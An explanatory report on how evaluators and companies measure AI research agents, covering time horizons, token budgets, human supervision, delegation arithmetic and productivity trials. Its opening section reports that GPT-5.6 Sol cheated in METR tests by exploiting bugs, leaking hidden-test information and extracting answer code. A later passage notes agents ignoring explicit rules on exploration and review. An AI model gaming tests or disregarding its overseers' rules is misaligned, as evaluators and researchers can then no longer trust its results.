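There are so few long tasks that a handful of disputed attempts can decide the result. METR (2026) had this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. It counts a model as cheating when the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

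| How METR treats the cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| It leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | far outside the range the suite can measure |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. At the pace METR originally measured, a doubling about every seven months, models would need more than two and a half years to improve that much. Whether GPT-5.6 Sol looks like an intern in OpenAI's sense also depends on the rule. Its horizon is about a day and a half of work under the standard rule and almost seven weeks if cheating counts as success.

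Counting cheating as failure makes sense when the question is how much useful work an agent delivers, because a researcher can't use a program that merely returns the expected answer. But a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, in which case this standard rule understates its ability. Leaving the attempts out avoids guessing whether it could have, but left METR with no data for several of the informative long tasks. Counting them as successes mostly rewards skill at exploiting tests.

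METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks. It also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have produced a different horizon. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

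### Once in six attempts, or every time

Two agents with the same 50% success rate can differ greatly in how much a researcher can depend on them. One might solve the same half of the tasks every time and always fail the rest, while the other has an even chance on every task. METR found a mixture of these patterns in GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, around that model's 50% horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

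Suppose each agent attempts 60 tasks six times, and that "mixed results" means an even chance. All three averages are 50%, but the other counts are far apart:

| Agent | Average success | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all six times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves 30 tasks, never the other 30 | 50% | 30 | 30 |
| Has an even chance on every task | 50% | about 59 | about 1 |
| Like GPT-5: 20 always, 20 never, 20 with an even chance | 50% | about 40 | about 20 |

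A company that counted tasks solved at least once could report that the second agent can do nearly everything on the list, but a researcher who gave it one of those tasks would have only an even chance of getting a correct result. She would be better off with the first agent, because she could learn over time which kinds of task to give it. Repeated attempts would not help with the first agent, but they would be very useful with the second if she could easily recognise the successful ones.

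"Reliably" in a claim should therefore refer to the last column, or at least to the success rate on each kind of task. A time horizon can't provide either measure, because the fitted curve is the same for all three agents if their tasks have the same lengths. Six runs are also too few to show that an agent is dependable on a particular task, since an agent with an 80% chance of success on each run would pass all six about 26% of the time.

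### How much computing the agent may use

An agent can also fail because it runs out of tokens, the fragments of words in which models read and write text. Evaluators usually limit how many tokens an agent may use on a task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, studied this limit in 2026. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports how success changes as the limit rises, whereas a standard evaluation would report one score at one limit.

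On cybersecurity tasks, increasing the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task raised the best models' 80% horizon from roughly two hours to 14. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when they had 10 million tokens or more. In one exercise, a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

The likely reason is that longer tasks require more tokens. AISI compared the length of each task with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it, using its own cybersecurity tasks and METR's software tasks. The number of tokens rose with task length raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task twice as long needed roughly 1.6 to 2 times as many. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off attempts at the longest tasks first and leaves short ones unaffected. If evaluators count interrupted attempts as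 failures, they will underestimate the length of the tasks the agent could have completed with more tokens.

The token limit also affects comparisons between models. Newer models gained more from a higher limit, and over the past year the horizon grew about 60% faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A chart that keeps the same small limit for years could miss much of the progress. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, which the averages don't show. A team that switches to a newer model should therefore retest the tasks that the old one handled well.

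An agent can use a larger budget for one long attempt, with time to explore and correct mistakes, or for several shorter attempts in parallel. More computing helps most where the agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. On HealthBench, a set of healthcare tasks, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The same may be true of research without a clear score. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' first two attempts at open questions used less than half of their model budget, so a higher limit would have helped them little.

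The right token budget for a test depends on how many tokens the agents would be given in practice. A result at 50 million tokens is good evidence mainly for laboratories that would use that many. A claim about days-long tasks should at least include the token limit and whether success was still rising when the agents reached it.

### From tidy tasks to research work

METR chose self-contained tasks with clear success criteria, which makes the comparison with people fair but also makes the tasks more clearly defined than most work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes some of the differences from real work that METR itself lists. A program has to be able to score every solution, so there is less room for value judgments. The agent never has to coordinate or compete with other agents, few tasks require it to use a limited resource sparingly, and a mistake has serious consequences in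 very few. An AI researcher may have to share a limited number of chips with colleagues and can lose a day's computing to one wrong setting.

Witkin concludes that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace much of the workforce. Even if he is right, the benchmark can still provide evidence about an intern, since OpenAI claims only that its system can do well-defined tasks. It is harder to tell how much performance drops when tasks are less fully defined than those in a benchmark. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their results fell substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores. METR also expects time horizons to differ between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude.

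Company records support the same conclusion. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 agents succeeded without help 35% of the time on tasks from its own researchers that would take a person four to eight hours. Naam, a critic of forecasts based on benchmarks, calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes for work at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates that extend METR's results to the latest models are roughly nine hours, 33 times Naam's OpenAI figure, and six hours, 41 times the Google figure.

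Part of this gap comes from whose work is timed. METR times newcomers to a project, and people who know the project may be up to ten times as fast, according to an estimate that Naam cites. A task that takes an insider sixteen minutes could therefore count as more than two and a half hours on METR's scale. Even with the full factor of ten, a three- or fourfold gap would remain.

Impossible or ambiguous requests also shorten the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. If a tenth of requests were impossible to fulfil, an agent would have to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, but on only 56% of them to reach 50%. On the curve for Claude Opus 4.5, this would shorten the 80% horizon by more than two-thirds and the 50% horizon by about a third. Naam raised his figure for OpenAI to allow for such requests and for faulty tools, but the right size for that correction is uncertain. His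 comparison is good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate what agents do in daily work, though the factor of 33 or 41 is much less certain.

In its November update, METR directly tested some of the missing skills. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Designing an evaluation from scratch is more open-ended than the intern's work Pachocki described in April, where a researcher already has a specific idea for running an evaluation differently.

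The models improved at designing evaluations. METR rated the best results "clearly below the bar", but a year later newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". Two ratings are not enough to show a trend in hours, and Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on tasks without a checkable answer will remain hard to establish.

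## How human supervision changes the result

METR leaves its agents alone between the first instruction and the final answer. In a research group, people explain what they want, answer questions, stop an agent that has gone wrong and fix its work. The group can therefore get good results from an agent that would often fail by itself. Both the group's success rate and the unaided agent's are useful, but a rate that mixes the two doesn't measure either.

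### Four kinds of help

A researcher who wants to know why an evaluation score fell might begin by writing a page of instructions for an AI agent. An hour later she answers the agent's question about which of two data sets the team currently uses. In the afternoon she notices that the agent is testing the models on an outdated copy of the evaluation, and she stops it. The next morning she reads the report, finds a mislabelled chart and fixes it. She has specified the task, answered a question, corrected the work under way and reviewed the result.

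Each of these gives somebody else different information about the agent, so each needs its own record.

| Help | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying the task | the full instructions and files, the hours spent on them, and any causes or methods the person suggested | another user may be unable to write the same instructions |
| Answering questions | each question and answer, the minutes spent, and whether the agent could have found the answer in its files | a date or file name is a fact, but a choice between two methods is part of the research |
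| Correcting the work | the moment, what the person had noticed, and whether she redirected the agent or took over | the agent had missed something and might not have recovered |
| Reviewing the result | the hours of checking, the faults, who repaired them, and any errors that surfaced later | a reviewer can accept a wrong result |

Some kinds of human help are easy to misclassify. "Are you sure about that evaluation?" is a correction, even though it is phrased as a question. When a reviewer returns a report with comments and the agent revises it, her comments are also corrections, and the first version counts as a failure. If a researcher reads the agent's log every hour and finds nothing wrong, she has not intervened, but her time should still be recorded because she could leave the agent alone only after checking its log.

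Suppose a group records how much human help an agent needs on 100 tasks. The agent completes 30 of them from the instructions alone, 10 more after people answer its questions, and 25 more after corrections. In 15 cases a researcher has to repair the final result, and the group abandons the last 20. The group could truthfully report a success rate of 30%, 40%, 65% or 80%, depending on how much help it allows. The 30% is the agent's rate without further help, and even that depends on how good the instructions were.

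Instructions can make a large difference. The agents given Lin and colleagues' requests might have avoided many of their failures if a person had included the earlier decisions from the project's files. But instructions only help if agents follow them, and the agents in the six-day research experiments described by AI as Normal Technology ignored explicit rules about how long to explore and how often to ask for reviews.

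### OpenAI's records

The September announcement draws on sessions of OpenAI's own researchers between January and July 2026. OpenAI sorted the sessions with what it calls an agentic classifier, presumably a language model that can look up what became of the work before it assigns a label. The company grouped the tasks by its estimate of how long a person would need, and counted only those whose true outcome it could find. Its chart of success over time also omits every point with fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users.

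These exclusions are sensible, but they probably make the agents look somewhat better. Checking whether a program ran is easier than checking whether an explanation was right, so the remaining tasks are likely to be more clear-cut. Long tasks are presumably rarer than short ones, so they are more likely to fall below the limit of 50. A researcher may also spread a three-day job over several sessions, each of which would look like a shorter task.

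Success rates generally rose over the seven months. In the last six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved an intervention. If agents had completed 20% of all tasks of this length without help, for example, the success rate including tasks completed with help would have been above 40%.

The text of the announcement doesn't give success rates, but *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, September 2026) reports some from OpenAI's chart. Agents succeeded without intervention 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam estimates that the 80% time horizon without help, meaning the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, is roughly 15 minutes. The horizon for July was about the same as for the whole period. This is compatible with OpenAI's statement that success rates rose, because agents can improve on long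 tasks while the 80% horizon, which depends on short ones, barely moves.

A horizon of 15 minutes is short for a research intern, partly because people step in when helping is easy. During a ten-minute task, the researcher is often still at her desk and can type a correction in a few seconds. She may well step in where the agent would have recovered by itself, and the attempt then doesn't count as an unaided success. Work records can't show how often this happens, because nobody sees what the agent would have done next.

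Comparing tasks that had interventions with tasks that didn't is a poor way to judge the value of interventions, because people tend to step in when a task is going badly. Suppose 50 tasks go smoothly, nobody intervenes, and 45 succeed. Another 50 run into trouble, people intervene in all of them, and 25 succeed, where the agent alone would have completed five. The success rate is 90% without interventions and 50% with them, so the interventions look harmful even though they rescued 20 tasks.

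OpenAI's November update estimates that its agents' rate of success without help rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. According to Naam, the company had updated its methodology since September, so the September and November figures don't form one series. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they learned not to delegate tasks the agents were likely to fail, the rates would rise even if the agents hadn't improved.

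The rates also differ greatly between kinds of work, which the averages don't show. The table combines three rates that OpenAI highlights with two more from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

| Kind of work | Agent succeeds on its own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
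| Building environments in which models train or take tests | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Launching and monitoring a training run both belong to the "run" phase of Epoch AI's scheme, but a researcher would have to supervise them quite differently. She could probably let an agent monitor a run overnight and wake her if something looks wrong. Before an agent launches a run, she should check the settings. Some OpenAI researchers complained to the company about "AI slop", careless output that they have to review closely before using it at a larger scale.

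Google similarly reports in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that some components of AI research are becoming automated but humans remain involved.

### Tasks of a few days

OpenAI's definition depends on tasks of a few days, but the headline figures of November stop at eight hours. A rough estimate for longer tasks is possible if success falls with length as it does on METR's curve, where each doubling multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. Take three hours and six hours as typical lengths for the two groups. The odds in October were 0.46 / 0.54, or about 0.85, for the shorter tasks and 0.35 / 0.65, or about 0.54, for the longer ones. One doubling therefore multiplied the odds by 0.63. Three working days are 24 hours, two doublings beyond six hours, so the odds would be

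0.54 × 0.63 × 0.63 ≈ 0.21

which is a success rate of about 18%. The March figures give less than 4% by the same method.

Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and OpenAI's tasks may not follow METR's curve at all. However, when extended to shorter tasks, the October line gives a success rate of about 82% on 15-minute tasks, which is encouragingly close to Naam's adjusted estimate of 80% at 16 minutes. An agent that completes one in every five or six three-day tasks without help still fits the definition, but anyone who took the announcement to mean that researchers can hand over three days of work and usually get it back finished would be expecting far too much.

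It is harder to estimate how often tasks of more than a day succeed with help. The share of successes that involved an intervention would presumably be higher than for tasks of four to eight hours, because a longer task gives the agent more chances to make mistakes and the researcher more chances to notice them. OpenAI could resolve this by publishing the success rates for these longer tasks with and without intervention, along with the hours people spent on them.

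### Sessions without corrections at Anthropic

Anthropic sorts its employees' Claude sessions by how open-ended the task is. Claude is also the judge, and it counts a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer doesn't know what the answer will look like, Anthropic reports a success rate of 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier.

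One of these tasks began when a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computers. Claude changed one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag that caused the crashes, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally have taken two to three days. That is the length of task OpenAI's definition describes, and the problem was less clearly specified than the definition requires. But this is a single case that Anthropic chose to report, and Claude could test each guess because the jobs either crashed or didn't.

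Anthropic's 76% can't be compared with OpenAI's 35%. Anthropic's measure doesn't sort tasks by length, so some of its open-ended tasks may be short. OpenAI also tries to determine the true outcome of a task, while Anthropic's judge decides from the session whether the agent succeeded. A session in which the user overlooked an error might count as a success without corrections. As people come to trust an agent, they may check and correct its work less, which would raise the measured rate even if the agent stayed the same. The 50-point rise is probably too large for this to explain all of it, but the figures don't show how much less checking contributed.

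A much larger study shows how much the success rate depends on the definition of success. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions of the company's programming agent, Claude Code, by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Its strict measure, "verified success", requires both a favourable verdict from the model judge and hard evidence such as passing tests. People with at least an intermediate knowledge of their task reached verified success in 28% to 33% of sessions and at least partial success in 91% to 92%.

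### What the user knows

The study also examined how people and agents share the work by having Claude list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the person or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. A typical session had about four exchanges, and the agent took around ten actions per instruction. It took about 16 when it made most of the planning decisions and about eight when the person kept control of execution.

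Claude also rated each user's expertise in the task, which can differ from professional rank. An accountant who has never programmed but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert in that task. The figures for verified success and troubled sessions compare users who did the same kind of work, of similar value, in the same month.

| | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
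| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned after running into trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

When work ran into trouble, novices still reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Experts did this without watching every move, since a typical instruction from an expert set off 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice. An agent therefore seems autonomous partly because its supervisor knows what to ask for and recognises early that something has gone wrong. Most of the benefit came from moving from novice to intermediate, so the supervisor needs to understand the problem but doesn't have to be a world authority on it.

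The measure of expertise is somewhat circular. Claude inferred expertise partly from whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a session that happened to go well might make its user look more expert. Anthropic could not see whether anyone used the code afterwards, and it left out sessions in which no person took part. An earlier Anthropic study measured how long Claude Code runs and how often people approve its actions automatically, which shows how much freedom people give an agent but not whether that freedom was justified.

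The results on expertise are a reason to be cautious about extending OpenAI's claim to other users. OpenAI's researchers know their own systems and use agents all day. The same agent might do noticeably worse in a university group that has just subscribed to it, even on tasks of the same length.

### Choosing the next step

Human direction is worth the time it takes only if people make better choices than the agent would. In a test of 129 detours, Anthropic gave the models only the work up to the wrong turn. The judge preferred Claude Mythos Preview's next step to the researcher's 64% of the time. The figure was 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025.

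With 129 moments, each percentage is uncertain by eight or nine points in either direction, so the older model was no better than an even match for researchers at their worst. How the moments were selected matters more than this uncertainty. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If a researcher faced only these two kinds of moment, a model that won 64% of the detours and 20% of the rest would win most comparisons only if more than two thirds of her decisions were detours. If a quarter were detours, the model would win 31%. Nobody has measured the real proportion, but a working researcher is unlikely to make the wrong choice two times in three.

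The second set of moments also makes it less likely that the judge simply favored Claude's style, since a judge with that bias would have preferred the models' suggestions in both sets. The judge might still have overrated the suggestions in the first set, because nobody carried them out and it had to predict where they would lead.

An agent that often has a better idea when a person makes a mistake could be useful as a second opinion, though the person would still have to decide when to listen to it. One Anthropic employee described people's advantage as "seeing the bigger picture and thinking beyond the confines of the immediate task", which fits the agent's low score on the moments when people had chosen well.

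### Testing the effect of help

A fair test would randomly assign tasks to three groups. In the first, agents would get only the instructions. In the second, people could answer questions, and in the third, they could also make corrections. Graders who didn't know which group each result came from would score the results, and everyone would record their time. If agents succeed on 35% of tasks alone and corrections raise this to 55%, the experimenters would need a little over 90 tasks in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

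None of the experiments so far has this form. Chen and colleagues came closest when they gave some of their agents human ideas to start from, which didn't improve the results. But those agents could see a score for every attempt, so they had less need for a person to tell them that an approach was failing. The company records come from work without reliable scores, but there people choose to help in the cases that need it.

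Agents allow a second kind of experiment that would be impossible with human interns. Since an agent runs on a computer, a laboratory can save its files and conversation just before a correction, then give the correction to one copy and let another continue without it. Repeating this over a few hundred interventions would show how many were necessary, how many made no difference and how many did harm. Anthropic's test of next steps does part of this by reconstructing the moment of choice, but nobody continued the session from there.

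### When delegation saves time

A failed attempt may still contain work worth keeping, so what a researcher gains by delegating depends partly on how long repairs take. If she delegates a task, she spends s hours specifying it and r hours reviewing the result. The agent succeeds with probability p. If it fails, she needs f hours to repair the work or do it again, so her average time is

s + r + (1 − p) × f

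In an invented example, a researcher can do a task herself in 16 hours or delegate it to an agent that succeeds 60% of the time. If she delegates, she needs one hour to specify the task, two to review the result and 16 to redo it if the agent fails. Her average is 1 + 2 + 0.4 × 16 = 9.4 hours, so delegation saves 6.6 hours on average. With the other values unchanged, delegation saves time on average only if the agent's success rate is above 3 / 16, or about 19%.

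The repair time f matters as much as the success rate. Most of the failed attempts by Lin and colleagues' best model missed only one or two checklist items, and a researcher might fix such a result in a few hours. If f is 6 hours, her average falls to 5.4 hours, and delegation would save time even if every attempt needed repair. But if she has to spend half a day working out what the agent did before she can start again, f may be 20 hours. Her average is then 11 hours, and the break-even success rate rises to 35%.

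Corrections during the work add a term. If they take c hours and raise the success rate from p to q, they pay as long as

c < (q − p) × f

Raising the success rate from 60% to 80% on the 16-hour task is worth up to 3.2 hours of her time. By the same reasoning, an extra hour spent on the instructions is worthwhile if it raises the success rate by more than about six percentage points. The average does not include time lost switching between tasks. She may lose another 20 minutes to a two-minute correction if it interrupts something difficult.

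For a three-day task, the rough estimate of the success rate without help is 18%. Even if specifying and reviewing still took only three hours, the researcher would spend an average of 3 + 0.82 × 24, or about 22.7 hours, compared with 24 hours if she did the task herself. If four hours of corrections raised the success rate to 60%, her average would fall to 3 + 4 + 0.4 × 24, or 16.6 hours. Checking on the agent regularly might therefore increase the time she saves from about one hour to about seven, so an intern "under human direction" could be a real help on tasks that it seldom finishes alone.

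### Errors that get past the review

Failures that she doesn't notice add to these hours. If she misses a share m of them and each one wastes L hours of later work, her average time becomes

s + r + (1 − p) × [(1 − m) × f + m × L]

For the 16-hour task with a 60% success rate, the results are:

| Share of failures she misses | A missed error costs 40 hours | 80 hours | 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
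| None | 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| 10% | 10.4 | 12.0 | 15.2 |
| 25% | 11.8 | 15.8 | 23.8 |
| 50% | 14.2 | 22.2 | 38.2 |

If the researcher misses a quarter of the agent's failures and loses two working weeks to each one she misses, almost all the benefit of delegating disappears, even though the agent is as good as before. If she loses a month to each missed failure, delegating is much worse than doing the work herself. Her own work also contains mistakes, and a complete comparison would count those too.

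Longer reviews often save more time than they take. If a missed failure loses 80 hours, an extra hour of checking is worthwhile if it lowers the share of failures that reviewers miss (m) by about four percentage points. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, it would have to lower m by about 16 points, because there are fewer failures to catch. It is therefore reasonable to check a reliable agent less, but a reviewer who has found nothing wrong in nine reports will probably read the tenth less carefully, so m may rise as the agent improves.

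Automated review can catch some of what people miss. Anthropic had Claude review earlier changes to its code and found that this would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. If a second reader caught a third of the failures the researcher missed, her share of missed failures would fall from 25% to about 17%, and her average time from 15.8 to 13.7 hours, not counting the time she spends on false alarms. Reasoning errors in research may be harder to catch than bugs.

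People can review a result more quickly when they have something independent to compare it with. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software but can't judge if the science is right* covers a field report by OpenAI and academic partners on eight projects to update research software, mostly in biology. In one, the agents rebuilt a program that finds where short pieces of genetic sequence belong in a genome. The original has more than 20,000 lines of code, and checking the new one line by line would have taken a very long time, so the team ran both programs on 10,000 sequences from yeast cells. The outputs matched in 99.815% of cases for one kind of sequence and 99.883% for another. A person still has to decide whether the remaining differences matter and whether yeast is a good enough test for human data.

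New research has no earlier program to check results against. The agents in the eight projects could not reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct. The Decoder reports that much of the labour moved from writing code to verifying results. Verification requires someone who still understands the project, and people may lose that understanding if agents do most of the work.

Infobae reported that by October, OpenAI's agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each calendar day. A researcher who spent all eight hours of a day supervising would have about 84 minutes for each of those agent workdays. An Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". A reviewer in that state takes longer and misses more errors.

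## Measuring the productivity effect by experiment

A researcher who hands a task to an agent doesn't find out how long it would have taken her. An experiment can estimate this by comparing tasks people do with AI to similar tasks they do without it. But people use "productivity" for three quantities: the time AI saves on work they would have done anyway, the extra output they produce in a week, and the value of that output.

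### Time, output and value

Suppose a researcher runs five experiments a week, each of which takes eight hours of her time. With an agent, each takes six. Her share of the team's chips doesn't allow a sixth experiment, so she spends the ten free hours on twenty small programs for displaying results, at half an hour each. By hand, each program would have taken five hours, and she would never have bothered. If a program is worth a fiftieth of an experiment, her week changes as follows:

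| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her time for the five experiments | 40 hours | 30 hours | 25% less |
| Finished pieces of work | 5 | 25 | 5 times as many |
| Time the week's work would take by hand | 40 hours | 140 hours | 3.5 times as much |
| Value, counted in experiments | 5 | 5.4 | 8% more |

A company could honestly quote any of these changes. If somebody asked the researcher how long her week's work would have taken without AI, she would say 140 hours, and the AI would seem to have made her 3.5 times as productive.

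In a May 2026 note, METR (2026) calls the two time measures "uplift on old tasks" and "uplift on new tasks". It shows that the gain in value lies between them if people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time well. In one example, an engineer spends an eight-hour day on documents and pull requests (proposed code changes). A document takes one hour with or without AI, while a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The value of the day's work is √(documents × pull requests), so the engineer gets the most value by spending half the day on each. That yields four documents and 0.8 pull requests without AI, and four of each with it.

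The old day's work would now take 4.8 hours instead of eight, so the uplift on old tasks is 67%. The new day's work would take 24 hours by hand, so the uplift on new tasks is 200%. The value rises by 124%, a factor of √(4 × 4) / √(4 × 0.8), or about 2.24.

The researcher's 8% falls well below this range, since her uplift on old tasks is 33%. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves METR's result for cases where doing twice as much of everything would be worth twice as much. The researcher can't do twice as much of everything, because the chips limit her to five experiments. Many AI researchers probably face a similar limit.

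METR uses the name "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI lets them do it with little effort. One of *Formal Uplift*'s two authors began making personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. The apps would once have taken him months, but he had built almost none before, which suggests that he never valued them much. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, gives examples from the office, including writing a program that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single check. With enough such tasks, the uplift on new tasks can exceed the gain in value by any factor.

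AI can also increase output without saving time. Liu and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, randomly gave 11 teaching assistants AI drafts of feedback for some students on a machine learning course. The assistants wrote feedback more often when they had a draft, but they spent more time on feedback in total. The extra feedback may well have been good for the students, but it would have appeared as a loss if only time saved had been measured.

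### From completion times to a percentage

A randomised trial can measure the time AI saves on tasks people would have done anyway. Participants first list their tasks, then a coin flip decides for each one whether they may use AI. With enough tasks, the two groups of tasks are about equally difficult, so AI is the likely cause of any difference in completion time that is too large to be chance.

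Analysts usually compare the logarithms of the times, because AI tends to save a proportion of the time and not a fixed number of minutes. Take an invented trial with three tasks in each group. The tasks without AI take 60, 120 and 240 minutes, and the tasks with AI take 30, 90 and 270. The average natural logarithm is 4.7875 without AI and 4.4998 with it. The difference is the coefficient β, which converts to a percentage as follows:

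β = 4.4998 − 4.7875 = −0.2877

change in time = exp(β) − 1 = 0.75 − 1 = −25%

A task therefore takes 25% less time with AI, which is the same as completing a third more tasks per hour (1 / 0.75 is about 1.33). Reports use "speedup" for both figures.

The ordinary averages in this example are 140 and 130 minutes, a difference of only 7%. The two methods disagree because AI saves a lot of time on the short task but adds time on the long one, so the times with AI vary more. exp(β) equals the ratio of the average times only if the logarithms of the times have the same spread in both groups. If an agent usually saves time but occasionally wastes a day, β may show a clear gain while the total hours barely fall. A trial of long tasks should therefore report the total hours too.

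Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, add a correction for difficulty. Before the coin flip, each participant forecasts how long the task would take without AI. The analysis then fits the equation

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

where T is the completion time, F is the forecast, and AI is 1 if the participant may use AI and 0 otherwise. α is a constant, δ measures how closely the times follow the forecasts, and ε is the remaining variation. The forecasts account for much of the difference between easy and hard tasks, so the same number of tasks gives a more precise estimate of β. They can't bias the result, because nobody knows the outcome of the coin flip when making them.

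The confidence interval converts in the same way. If a larger trial found the same β of −0.288 with a standard error of 0.15, the 95% interval would be −0.288 ± 1.96 × 0.15, or −0.582 to 0.006. Converting both ends gives a range from 44% less time to 1% more. The estimated saving would be 25%, but the interval would barely include no saving.

### METR's trial of early 2025

METR, where Becker and Rush work, ran its trial from February to June 2025 and published the results that July. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. They had worked on these projects for an average of five years. They were paid $150 an hour and supplied their own tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, which typically took about two hours. When the coin flip allowed AI, they could use any tool or none. Most used the code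 editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Programmers in the trial took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI than without it, with an interval from 2% to 39%. They had forecast that AI would reduce their completion times by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had reduced them by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted reductions of 39% and 38%.

Becker and colleagues looked for mistakes in the trial that could explain the result. Screen recordings gave almost the same slowdown as the programmers' records of their time. The recordings also showed three uses of forbidden AI in 54 tasks, too few to matter much. A simple comparison of average times gives a larger slowdown of 34%, partly because the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder.

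The most likely explanation is that these developers were very hard to help. They knew their projects thoroughly, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code and had many unwritten rules. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Instructing the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its work took up part of the time they saved on writing code and searching for information.

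The programmers were good at judging how long a task would take and had some idea of where AI would help. On tasks where they expected to save at least a third of the time, AI did not slow them down. But they were still wrong about the average effect after dozens of hours of practice.

Other trials found gains, but often used a different measure. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) cites three field experiments by Cui and colleagues, in which 4,867 professional developers completed about 26% more tasks with an AI assistant. Less experienced developers gained more. Becker and colleagues object that people with AI may split the same work into more tasks, which would raise the count without raising productivity. Even if nobody did this, the results are compatible, since a tool can help newcomers and still slow down someone who has known the code for five years.

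### People who refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. By then many were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026 METR (2026) published estimates from more than 800 tasks but warned that they were unreliable.

| Programmers | Tools | Change in completion time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
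| The original 16 | early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of them again | from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new ones | from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

For the returning programmers, the estimate moved from a clear slowdown to a probable speedup, although both new intervals include zero. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, because the trial had trouble attracting the people and tasks that AI helps most. More programmers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. Another compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour,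 so programmers gave up less money by declining.

An invented example shows how much withheld tasks can lower the measured saving. Suppose a group has 100 tasks, and AI reduces the time by 5% on 60 of them and by 60% on the other 40. Averaging the logarithms of the time ratios gives an overall saving of 33%. If people withhold 30 of the 40 tasks on which AI helps most, the trial will find a saving of only 16%. The coin flip still makes the comparison fair, but only for the 70 tasks that people submitted.

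Tasks can also drop out after the coin flip. One programmer finished none of the tasks he had to do without AI. If people give up mainly on the hardest of these, the times recorded without AI will be too short, and AI will again look less useful than it is.

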